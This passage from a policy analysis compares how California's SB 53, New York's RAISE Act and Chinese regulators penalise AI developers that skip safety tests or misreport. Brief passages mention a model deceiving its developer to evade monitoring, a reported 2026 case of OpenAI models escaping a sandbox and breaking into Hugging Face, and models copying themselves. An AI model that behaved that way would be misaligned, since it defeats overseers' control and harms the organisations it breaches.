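The committee's staff called SB 53's final penalty "much more lenient" than the one in SB 1047. Under SB 1047, a developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The two bills are not directly comparable, because SB 1047 attached these penalties to actual harm or an imminent risk to public safety, while SB 53 penalises a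 missing document even if nobody was hurt.

Anthropic, which supported SB 53, put less weight on the size of the penalty. It argued that the main developers already published safety frameworks but that competition could tempt them to cut back. A legal duty on all of them, it said, would remove that temptation. This argument is plausible for companies that would be embarrassed to break the law, but less convincing for a company willing to pay the penalty. ARI quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

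### How violations come to light

With no inspectors, California depends on companies reporting themselves, on their employees, and on outsiders who read what the companies publish.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

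The July version of the bill was broader, covering loss of control that damaged property, and unauthorised access to a model's weights even if no one was hurt. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the final wording did not require OpenAI to report that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

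Incident reports are therefore a poor way to discover skipped tests. A developer that skips a test has nothing to report if no incident follows. The public will not learn much from the reports either, because they are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but it will be anonymized. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office is required to review only those reports from developers.

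Employees are more likely to know that a test did not happen. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the law's disclosure rules. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem through it.

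Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing SB 53's whistleblower protections. One amendment removed contractors, and the committee noted that this leaves outside auditors and red-teamers (people hired to attack a model to find its weaknesses) unprotected under the law. They are often best placed to report that a company ignored a bad result or cut a test short.

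The gap may be smaller for employees than it looks. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of state law to the authorities. Since SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework, a software engineer outside the safety team who reported a skipped test could probably rely on the older law. The business groups made a similar point when they argued that AI companies needed no special whistleblower rules.

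The penalty section of SB 53 covers four failures, and retaliation is not one of them. An employee whom the company punishes has to sue, and Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes the available relief as limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees. This relief is modest for someone who may lose a career and substantial company stock.

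Outside watchdogs can compare what a company promised with what it published, because the framework and the reports on new models are public. This takes few resources and no legal powers. It works well for finding missing documents and broken promises to publish, but it cannot show whether the company ran a test badly or misreported the result. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made three complaints of this kind in 2026. The most straightforward concerned SpaceXAI, which, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, may have broken the law by releasing Grok 4.5 without a transparency report. The other two concerned OpenAI.

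### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal system for classifying risks. At that level, the framework required extra safeguards against misalignment, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding capabilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, according to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026).

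OpenAI denied any violation but conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". Its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex said that the safeguards were necessary only if a high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability, but it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

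The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified its framework before the release. Calvin, at Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. Both groups had supported SB 53 in the legislature, so they had an interest in seeing the state enforce it.

The Attorney General would have had to prove that the framework required the safeguards and that OpenAI had not applied them. The second point seems to have been largely undisputed. On the first, a court would have to decide whether a company may determine what an ambiguous promise means in the same document that announces the release. If it may, a developer can reinterpret almost any commitment at the last minute. Lawyers often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a court might read a safety framework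 the same way, but SB 53 does not require this.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI transparency and safety laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Prosecutors normally decline to comment on investigations, which leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the state is building a case or has dropped the matter.

### The missing risk tiers

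The second complaint about OpenAI concerned the *Frontier Governance Framework* it published in May 2026. Its four risk categories are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI then released three models without publishing a risk tier for any of them in any category. The models were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

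OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. The company described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular legal requirements. But the newer document states that it is OpenAI's safety framework for the purposes of SB 53.

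OpenAI has not explicitly promised to publish a tier for each model. In its framework, OpenAI says that it reviews the tiers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, documents the results in a report, and publishes "details of these assessments" at launch. It could do all of this without disclosing a model's tier.

SB 53 itself is a bigger problem for OpenAI, because it requires the company to publish a summary of its risk assessments for each new model, including the results. According to OpenAI's framework, the company currently estimates the risk of loss of control. If it made that estimate for Astra, it should have published a summary. If it made no such estimate, it appears to have departed from its framework.

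OpenAI could answer that its other evaluations cover the same risks under different names. That defence works reasonably well for cyber offence, which the company did rate. It is weaker for loss of control, which, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess. The cautious phrase "where appropriate and practicable" might also help OpenAI defend itself against an accusation of breach.

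If a court agreed with the Midas Project and counted one violation per model, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. The Attorney General does not appear to have announced an SB 53 penalty over any of the Midas Project's complaints.

### Attempts to strengthen the law

On August 21, 2026, three weeks before this complaint became public, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. The request followed the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier.

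OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, before anyone outside the company uses them. It defined such incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

These changes would close a gap in the incident rules, but they would not require an audit or let the state inspect anything. They would add duties that a company could violate without raising the $1 million cap on the penalty for each violation.

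*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, who suspected that the proposal might also benefit OpenAI commercially, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had already paid for much of this monitoring, while smaller competitors would have to start from scratch. OpenAI made a similar argument against state rules in 2025, when it told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but young companies often could not.

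No amendment to SB 53 along these lines appears to have passed in 2026. The request came very late in the legislative session, which effectively ended with the governor's September 30 signing deadline (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). Newsom did sign other AI bills, including some on independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). In November, Singer and colleagues still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

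Audits would reveal more skipped tests than wider incident reporting would, because an auditor could ask for the test records. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of AI developers, according to the Center for AI Safety. In California, Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". From 2027, the law requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The department does not have to review the penalty, and only the legislature can change the definitions or the penalty.

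## New York's RAISE Act and the federal contest over state penalties

New York will begin enforcing the RAISE Act, a close copy of California's law, on January 1, 2027. The act allows higher penalties for repeat violations, and it creates a permanent office to supervise developers, which California doesn't have. How long either state can enforce its law depends partly on the federal government, because the Trump administration wants to replace state AI rules with a single national policy.

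### Which failures can lead to a penalty

Law firms' summaries of the RAISE Act disagree on several points of enforcement, so the enacted text is a safer guide. Section 1427 of the General Business Law, in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), allows the Attorney General to sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The penalties cover the same four failures as California's: missing or non-compliant documents, prohibited false statements, unreported incidents, and departures from the developer's own safety framework.

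The summaries differ most on false statements. Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026) says the Act has no enforcement mechanism for its ban on misleading claims about catastrophic risk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, mentions penalties only for false statements connected with a developer's framework. But section 1427 refers to the whole subdivision on false statements, which covers claims about both catastrophic risk and the framework. A large developer that publicly understated how much its model could help someone build a biological weapon would therefore risk a penalty, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Davis Polk's description is accurate for smaller frontier developers, which must obey the ban but face no penalty under this section.

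The Act doesn't define a "subsequent violation" either. Suppose a company releases three models without the required summaries of its risk assessments. If the second and third failures both count as subsequent violations, the maximum penalty is $7 million ($1 million + $3 million + $3 million), compared with $3 million in California. But a court might decide that the higher cap applies only after the state has won a first case, since a company that has already lost once has less excuse. The maximum would then be $3 million, as in California.

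### The amendment and the loss of injunctions

The version that Governor Hochul signed on December 19, 2025 set penalties ten times as high. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the earlier caps as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for subsequent ones. Hochul had signed the law on condition that the legislature amend it. Legislators introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026 and finished passing it on March 11, according to Wiley.

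Hochul's published objection was that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Vague duties are a fair reason to rewrite the duties, and perhaps to be lenient at first, but they don't explain a 90% cut in the penalty for breaking the rewritten ones. The cut was probably meant to match California's law. The amendment also adopted California's revenue threshold for large developers, replacing a definition based on computing power.

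The amendment removed a second sanction, which may have mattered more than the monetary penalties. The older text, which appears in Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026), let the Attorney General ask a court for "injunctive or declaratory relief" (declaratory relief is a formal ruling on whether conduct is lawful). Section 1427 now mentions neither form of relief.

New York's Attorney General may still be able to get an injunction under another law. Section 1424 of the RAISE Act preserves remedies that exist elsewhere, and section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law allows the Attorney General to seek a court order against "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" in business (as reproduced by Leagle). Section 63(12), enacted in 1956, became famous when Attorney General Letitia James used it to sue Donald Trump. *Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12)* (Allen and Vacco, 2024) explains that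 it also gives her broad authority to investigate. She has also used it against nursing homes and debt relief companies.

This route has two weaknesses in a case about testing. First, the illegality has to be repeated or persistent, so a single skipped test might not qualify. Second, the court would enforce duties about documents, incident reports and a company's own promises. It might well order a company to publish a missing risk assessment or run a test it promised in its framework, but the RAISE Act gives the court no general ground for banning a dangerous model.

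A missing disclosure statement could be an exception. Under section 1428, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed this statement and paid its fees. A company that refused would be operating illegally every day, and a court could in principle order it to stop until it complied. Large developers could easily avoid this, since the statement is a short form about the company.

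### The supervising office

The RAISE Act sets up an office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The state has named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The office receives incident reports and regular summaries of risks from internal use of models, recommends changes to the law, and writes an annual report starting in 2028.

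The disclosure statement mostly gives DIGIT contact and ownership details. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires company names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the previous five years, while a publicly traded one must list only owners of 50% or more. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if something important changes. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders will be able to notice if a company they expect to see is missing.

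Large developers also pay the full cost of administering the Act, which the Department divides among them in "pro rata shares", a phrase the Act does not define. If the office cost $10 million a year and ten companies shared the bill equally, each would pay $1 million a year, equal to the maximum penalty for a first violation. This funding should make the office less vulnerable to a tight state budget, although the state still decides how many people to hire.

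Without suing, DIGIT can charge a company $1,000 a day until it files its statement or corrects false information in it. For overdue fees, DIGIT can levy an amount equal to what the company owes. The wording of section 1428 ties the daily charge only to the filing, although Davis Polk describes it as applying to overdue fees too. A year without a statement would cost $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to have to file one. The Attorney General could perhaps seek up to $1 million as well, since the daily charge comes "in addition to any other penalty".

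DIGIT cannot penalise a skipped test itself, but the Act requires it to consider sending incident reports and risk summaries to the Attorney General.

### Why the office may matter more than the cap

DIGIT's most useful power is probably writing rules. The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) authorises it to adopt regulations that implement the Act, and to consider further reporting or publication requirements where these would help safety and transparency. In California, a developer can write a vague framework and no agency has clear authority to demand a better one. New York's wording is slightly stricter, requiring a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each of the ten topics. DIGIT could issue a rule defining sufficient detail, for instance the name of each test, the version of the model tested and the result that would trigger extra safeguards.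 A framework without these would then arguably not be a "compliant document", and the Attorney General could seek a penalty.

The rulemaking power has limits. The examples in the rulemaking section all concern information, such as what a company discloses after an incident. A rule requiring every developer to run a particular biological weapons test would go well beyond them, and a developer would have a good case against it. New rules must also go through public notice and comment, which gives companies a chance to argue for weaker ones.

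A permanent office should also be better at noticing omissions, because only someone who reads consecutive quarterly summaries can see that a risk in one is missing from the next. Officials who deal with the same few companies for years will learn what a normal summary looks like and can ask the company's contact person about an odd one. They may also be able to compare information with other states. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential safety reports between states. This would reveal whether a company had given New York and California different accounts of the same model.

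But DIGIT still depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The RAISE Act gives it no express power to enter a developer's offices, demand raw test results or run its own tests on a model. Better detection also can't make up for a low cap on penalties. If the office raised the chance of a penalty from 10% to 50%, the expected penalty for a first violation would rise from at most $100,000 to at most $500,000. Both sums are small for a company with billions in revenue. The office could make a large difference to companies that intend to comply but are careless, but it could do less to influence a company that has decided it can afford the penalty.

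Unlike SB 53, the Act has no whistleblower protections of its own. New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, probably fills much of this gap. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, and it also covers individual contractors, whom SB 53 does not cover.

### Preparations for January 2027

Governor Hochul announced the first full-time employee of DIGIT, the state's new AI oversight office, on September 21, 2026, little more than three months before enforcement begins. The new deputy director, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who previously led compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The week before, Attorney General James's office had publicized an online portal where technology workers can report dangerous or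 potentially illegal AI development.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10. A week later James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the unit is hiring and that Cristy Phillips, formerly a special counsel in the attorney general's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. DIGIT does not appear to have issued binding rules yet, so the first frameworks will probably follow only the Act's text.

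New York is also building some capacity to test models itself. SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026), a press release from the governor, describes a centre at Binghamton University that will bring together more than 80 researchers to test advanced AI systems using Empire AI, a $500 million computing project. The centre's findings could show that a developer's published claims are wrong, which would help the Attorney General bring a case. But the RAISE Act doesn't require developers to give the centre access to unreleased models, so it will have to rely on public versions or the companies' cooperation.

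Some legislators already want much stronger powers. At the end of October, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), it would require state-licensed examiners to evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. The bill would let DIGIT limit the computing power a developer uses for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. It would also let the Attorney General ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including by restricting a model's deployment in New York.

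The bill, which is still only a proposal, would restore the power to seek injunctions that the March amendment removed, and add a much wider one. It would also cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on developing frontier models over three years, whatever their revenue. That would include well-funded laboratories with little to sell, which currently escape penalties in both New York and California.

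### Federal attempts to override state laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 about a week before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act. The order called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy. Trump also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state standards.

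An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, requires an act of Congress or an agency regulation that Congress has authorised. The order therefore works mainly through pressure and lawsuits.

Opponents could challenge the RAISE Act in court by arguing that New York is regulating interstate commerce, which is Congress's job. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law restricting pork sales even though it mostly affected farms outside the state. The RAISE Act also applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, a limit that Morrison Foerster did not find in SB 53. That limit might make New York's law somewhat easier to defend.

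A free speech argument looks more dangerous for both states. Their laws force companies to publish how they judge and manage risks, and in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that forced social media companies to report on how they moderated certain kinds of content. New York could answer that safety frameworks are more like a factory's safety plan than an opinion on public controversies, because they describe a company's own product and procedures. Even if a court struck down the publication rules, the Act's severability clause would preserve the rest, including the confidential reports to DIGIT.

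No court appears to have blocked the RAISE Act by early December 2026, and New York was still registering developers for the January start. The threat of a lawsuit may still affect enforcement, since a small unit might hesitate to bring a first case that could prompt a challenge to the whole law.

Congress could settle the question by statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In November 2026, Ben Snyder of the advocacy group Encode was still citing the lack of federal AI policy as a reason for states to act, according to StateScoop. A federal statute that set a national minimum would leave New York's penalties in place, while one that prohibited states from regulating frontier models would end them.

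A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would harm American innovation, while Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility". The worry about a patchwork is reasonable for state AI laws in general, but it is a fairly weak objection to the New York and California laws, because New York rewrote its law to match California's definitions and thresholds, and a company can use much the same framework in both states. The main extra burdens in New York are faster incident reports, the disclosure statement and the fees.

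### The voluntary federal framework

Trump's autumn 2026 AI safety framework is self-regulatory. A president cannot create a civil penalty without Congress, so a company would face no fine for ignoring a purely voluntary framework.

A company that publicly promised to follow the framework and then didn't would be in a weaker legal position, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. The Commission was already investigating AI developers in 2026. But it can usually seek penalties only if a company breaks an order the Commission has already obtained against it. The Commission would also have to choose to enforce a promise that the administration had deliberately left voluntary.

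State law could give voluntary federal standards more force. The RAISE Act requires a developer to explain how it incorporates national standards into its safety framework. If the developer commits in that framework to following a federal testing standard, New York's Attorney General can sue it for failing to do so.

DIGIT may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the RAISE Act's incident-reporting rule if the federal standard is about as strict or stricter. A developer that chose this option and then failed to meet the federal standard would violate the RAISE Act, according to the amendment text held by the New York State Senate. Davis Polk knew of no suitable federal standard in May 2026.

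### Daily penalties and fixed caps

Members of Congress have also proposed binding duties. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed in summer 2026 requiring developers to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut off their AI systems. A September 2026 bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would reportedly go further on penalties, imposing up to $250,000 per violation per day.

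A daily penalty, unlike a fixed cap, grows as long as the breach continues. The table shows the most a company could owe for one continuing breach, assuming a court treats it as a single violation under the RAISE Act.

| Penalty | After 4 days | After 90 days | After 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| DIGIT's charge for a missing disclosure statement | $4,000 | $90,000 | $365,000 |
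| Reported Schatz–Warner maximum | $1 million | $22.5 million | $91.25 million |

Under the fixed cap, a company that has withheld a risk assessment for four days gains little by publishing it on the fifth, except that a judge may treat a shorter breach as less severe. Under a penalty of $250,000 a day, the company would owe more for each further day of delay. DIGIT's charge also grows, but it would take 1,000 days to reach $1 million.

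Even the reported federal rate might not deter a company from skipping tests to launch early. In the invented example of a launch one month early, the company gained $20 million, or about $670,000 a day. One violation lasting 30 days would cost it at most $7.5 million, so it would still profit even if it were certain to pay. Three simultaneous violations would cost up to $22.5 million, which is more than the gain, but they would deter the company only if it expected to pay nearly the full amount.

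## China: administrative sanctions and suspension of service

Chinese regulators can punish an AI company, or take its service offline, without suing it. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which supervises the internet through national, provincial, city and district offices. On paper, its powers are stronger than any in California or New York. They are weakest against a company that has only skipped a safety assessment, because the large fines in Chinese law apply to other violations.

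### The assessment and the filing

The duties in Article 17 of the Interim Measures cover services that could sway public opinion, which in practice means most general chatbots. A company that runs its own model files the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) through the local office. A company that only calls a model someone else has filed needs just a simpler local registration. By October 31, 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered another 955, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Each app must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number, so an app without a number is easy to spot.

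In practice, officials test the service and can send the application back, and companies generally wait for clearance before a public launch, so "filing" involves more than informing the state. The wait for clearance may be the system's strongest sanction, because a company whose application falls short loses sales without anyone finding that it broke a rule.

The assessment differs considerably from the dangerous-capability tests that the EU requires. Its main guide is a national standard in effect since November 2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). An earlier technical document, from February 2024, listed 31 risks, from content that incites subversion of the state to discrimination and breaches of trade secrets. Under that document, providers were to put at least 1,000 test questions to the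 model and get acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. Developers were also to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but the document set no pass mark for any of these.

The Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not require a laboratory to assess a powerful model that it uses only internally or sells access to only abroad. California and New York at least require summaries of the risks from internal use.

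### The penalty article

Under Article 21 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), regulators first apply any penalties set by existing statutes, chiefly the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. If those statutes set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning or a public criticism and order the company to correct the violation by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the circumstances are serious.

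None of the three statutes specifically penalises a missing assessment of a generative AI service. A company that skipped its assessment, but leaked no data and produced no banned content, would therefore probably face only the fallback penalties, which don't include a fine. A draft from April 2023 included a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000), but the CAC and the six other agencies that issued the final version left it out.

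The lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that China's 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms also cover algorithms that generate content. The provisions require services that could sway public opinion to file their algorithms with regulators. If a company does not file and then refuses to correct this, or if the case is serious, regulators can fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum is about $14,000, which is too small to change a frontier developer's plans.

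Even the power to suspend service may be open to legal challenge. Ministries and agencies issued the Interim Measures, and China's Administrative Penalty Law allows rules of that rank to create only warnings, public criticism and limited fines. A company could argue that Article 21 therefore cannot lawfully create a power to suspend. Regulators could reply that suspension is a corrective measure, not a penalty. No AI company appears to have tested this in court, and few would want to sue an agency whose clearance they need for their next product.

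### Fines under the three statutes

Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on January 1, 2026 raised the maximum fine for ordinary security failures from 100,000 yuan to 2 million yuan (about $282,000) for most companies, according to DLA Piper's *China amendments to Cybersecurity Law effective 1 January 2026* (2025). For operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning networks such as power grids and payment systems whose failure would seriously harm the public, the maximum rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan. An ordinary chatbot developer probably faces the lower maximum.

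The table shows the full range of fines for the violations most relevant to an AI company, from the mildest cases to the worst.

| Violation | Fine on the company (yuan) | Fine on a responsible individual (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law: ordinary security duties | 10,000 to 2 million | 10,000 to 200,000 |
| Cybersecurity Law: the same duties, critical infrastructure | 50,000 to 10 million | 10,000 to 1 million |
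| Cybersecurity Law: failure to stop banned content | 50,000 to 10 million | 50,000 to 1 million |
| Data Security Law: ordinary data protection duties | 50,000 to 2 million | 10,000 to 200,000 |
| Personal Information Protection Law | up to 50 million, or 5% of the previous year's turnover | 10,000 to 1 million |

The highest fines apply only when the consequences are serious. For critical infrastructure, China Daily reports fines of 500,000 to 10 million yuan for harm such as a large data breach or the loss of a system's main functions. The Data Security Law also allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for mishandling "core" state data.

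Only the Personal Information Protection Law ties its maximum fine to turnover, and its 5% cap is higher than the 3% in the EU AI Act. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion yuan, the cap is 500 million yuan, which is 250 times the maximum fine for an ordinary security failure. A regulator that wants to impose a large fine on an AI company therefore needs a violation involving personal data. It might well find one, since developers hold enormous numbers of private conversations. But a fine for mishandling chat logs encourages other companies to protect their chat logs without giving them any new reason to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

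Unlike China's rules, the frontier AI laws of the EU, California and New York do not fine individuals. A fine of a million yuan is trivial for a large developer but could be more than a year's pay for the manager responsible. For serious violations involving personal data, regulators can also temporarily bar that manager from senior posts. Staff who face personal penalties might resist pressure to skip a step, at least where the law clearly requires it.

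Serious offences under the amended Cybersecurity Law can also lead to suspension, closure or the loss of a business licence, according to China Daily's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development*. The other two statutes contain similar powers.

The ride-hailing company DiDi received the largest sanction so far under these laws. In July 2021, days after DiDi listed its shares in New York, the CAC stopped it from registering new users and had its app removed from Chinese app stores. A year later, the CAC fined the company 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and its chief executive and president 1 million yuan each. The company's fine was between 4% and 5% of its 2021 turnover, close to the legal maximum. The case concerned personal data and national security, so it shows how severe sanctions can be when the state considers a matter important, but it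 is weak evidence of the likely penalty for skipping an AI assessment.

### Newer rules and drafts

China still has no national AI law that might impose a fine for a missing assessment. In October 2025, Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025) described work on a comprehensive law as stalled. The government has since revived it. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said on November 3, 2026, that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The government has not published a draft, so the penalties it would set are not publicly known.

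Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law covers AI. It mostly commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, according to the Library of Congress (2026). It also mentions risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it imposes no duties on companies.

New rules on human-like AI services, such as virtual companions, took effect on July 15, 2026. They forbid services to manipulate users emotionally or encourage dependence, and they include their own provisions on security assessments and algorithm filing (郭, 2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*). China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance told users they would withdraw customisable AI characters on the day the rules took effect.

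A draft revision of China's main regulation on internet services could matter more for assessments. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026), put out for comment in July 2026, would bar hosting companies from serving a provider that lacks the required approval. According to 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), the draft also repeats the duty to carry out a security assessment and adds a blacklist for serious offenders, whom regulators could restrict or ban from the industry. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the broadcaster that the blacklist would stop offenders from starting again under a new company name.

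The revision would be an administrative regulation, which ranks above the Interim Measures and can carry heavier penalties. Article 21 of the Interim Measures already provides for violations to be penalised under "laws and administrative regulations", so if the final text penalised a missing assessment, that penalty could apply to generative AI services without any change to the Interim Measures.

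### From a summons to a fine

Cases usually start with a local office, whose officials search for unfiled services, follow up public complaints and inspect platforms based in their area. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires a provider under inspection to explain its training data and algorithms and to give technical help. The power is broad but much vaguer than the EU's rules on access to a model's weights and source code.

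App stores also help find violations. Huawei added a check of generative AI filings to its store in 2026, and in November Apple gave developers a page for submitting compliance declarations for apps in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). A store that refuses unfiled apps catches many violations before a regulator opens a case. The check shows only whether a filing exists, so it cannot detect a poor assessment.

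Officials who find a fault commonly summon the company to a regulatory interview, where they describe the problem and the company's managers promise to fix it. An interview isn't formally a penalty, so officials can hold one without following the procedure a penalty requires. The company has good reason to cooperate, because the same officials may handle its next filing.

The authorities usually respond to a violation by ordering the company to correct it by a deadline, and may also issue a warning. If the company does not comply, or the case is serious, they can tell app stores to remove the app or order the company to suspend the service. Removal stops new downloads but often leaves existing users connected, as it did in DiDi's case, while suspension cuts off all users. The authorities can also suspend a single function.

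A company can ask for a hearing before the authority imposes a large fine or orders it to stop business. The authority normally has 90 days from opening a case to decide on a penalty, whereas the European Commission's only deadline is the limitation period. The company can appeal or sue afterwards, but the sanction normally takes effect in the meantime.

Most cases seem to end with a correction. Xinhua's *China cracks down on apps for infringement of personal information* (2026) gives rare figures for several kinds of outcome, from a 2026 campaign on personal data. The campaign was not about AI, but the CAC played a leading part in it. Regulators told the makers of more than 4,000 apps and software components to correct faults, publicly named over 1,100 and penalised more than 400, some by removal from app stores. That is roughly one penalty for every ten corrections.

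### Cases against generative AI services

The documented suspensions of AI services involve small companies. In 2024, a district office in Chongqing warned the operator of Kaishanhou, an AI writing website, and ordered the site to suspend its writing function for 15 days. The office acted because the site's model had generated banned content, not because an assessment was missing.

The clearest case involving an assessment came in March 2026 from Wuxi, in Jiangsu province. The local internet regulator summoned a company after finding that it had neither registered its AI application nor carried out the required safety evaluations, according to MLex's *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens* (2026). This is very close to what Western laws would call a failure to test. MLex mentions no sanction other than the summons. Because the company is unnamed,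 outsiders can't judge its size or find out whether it later complied.

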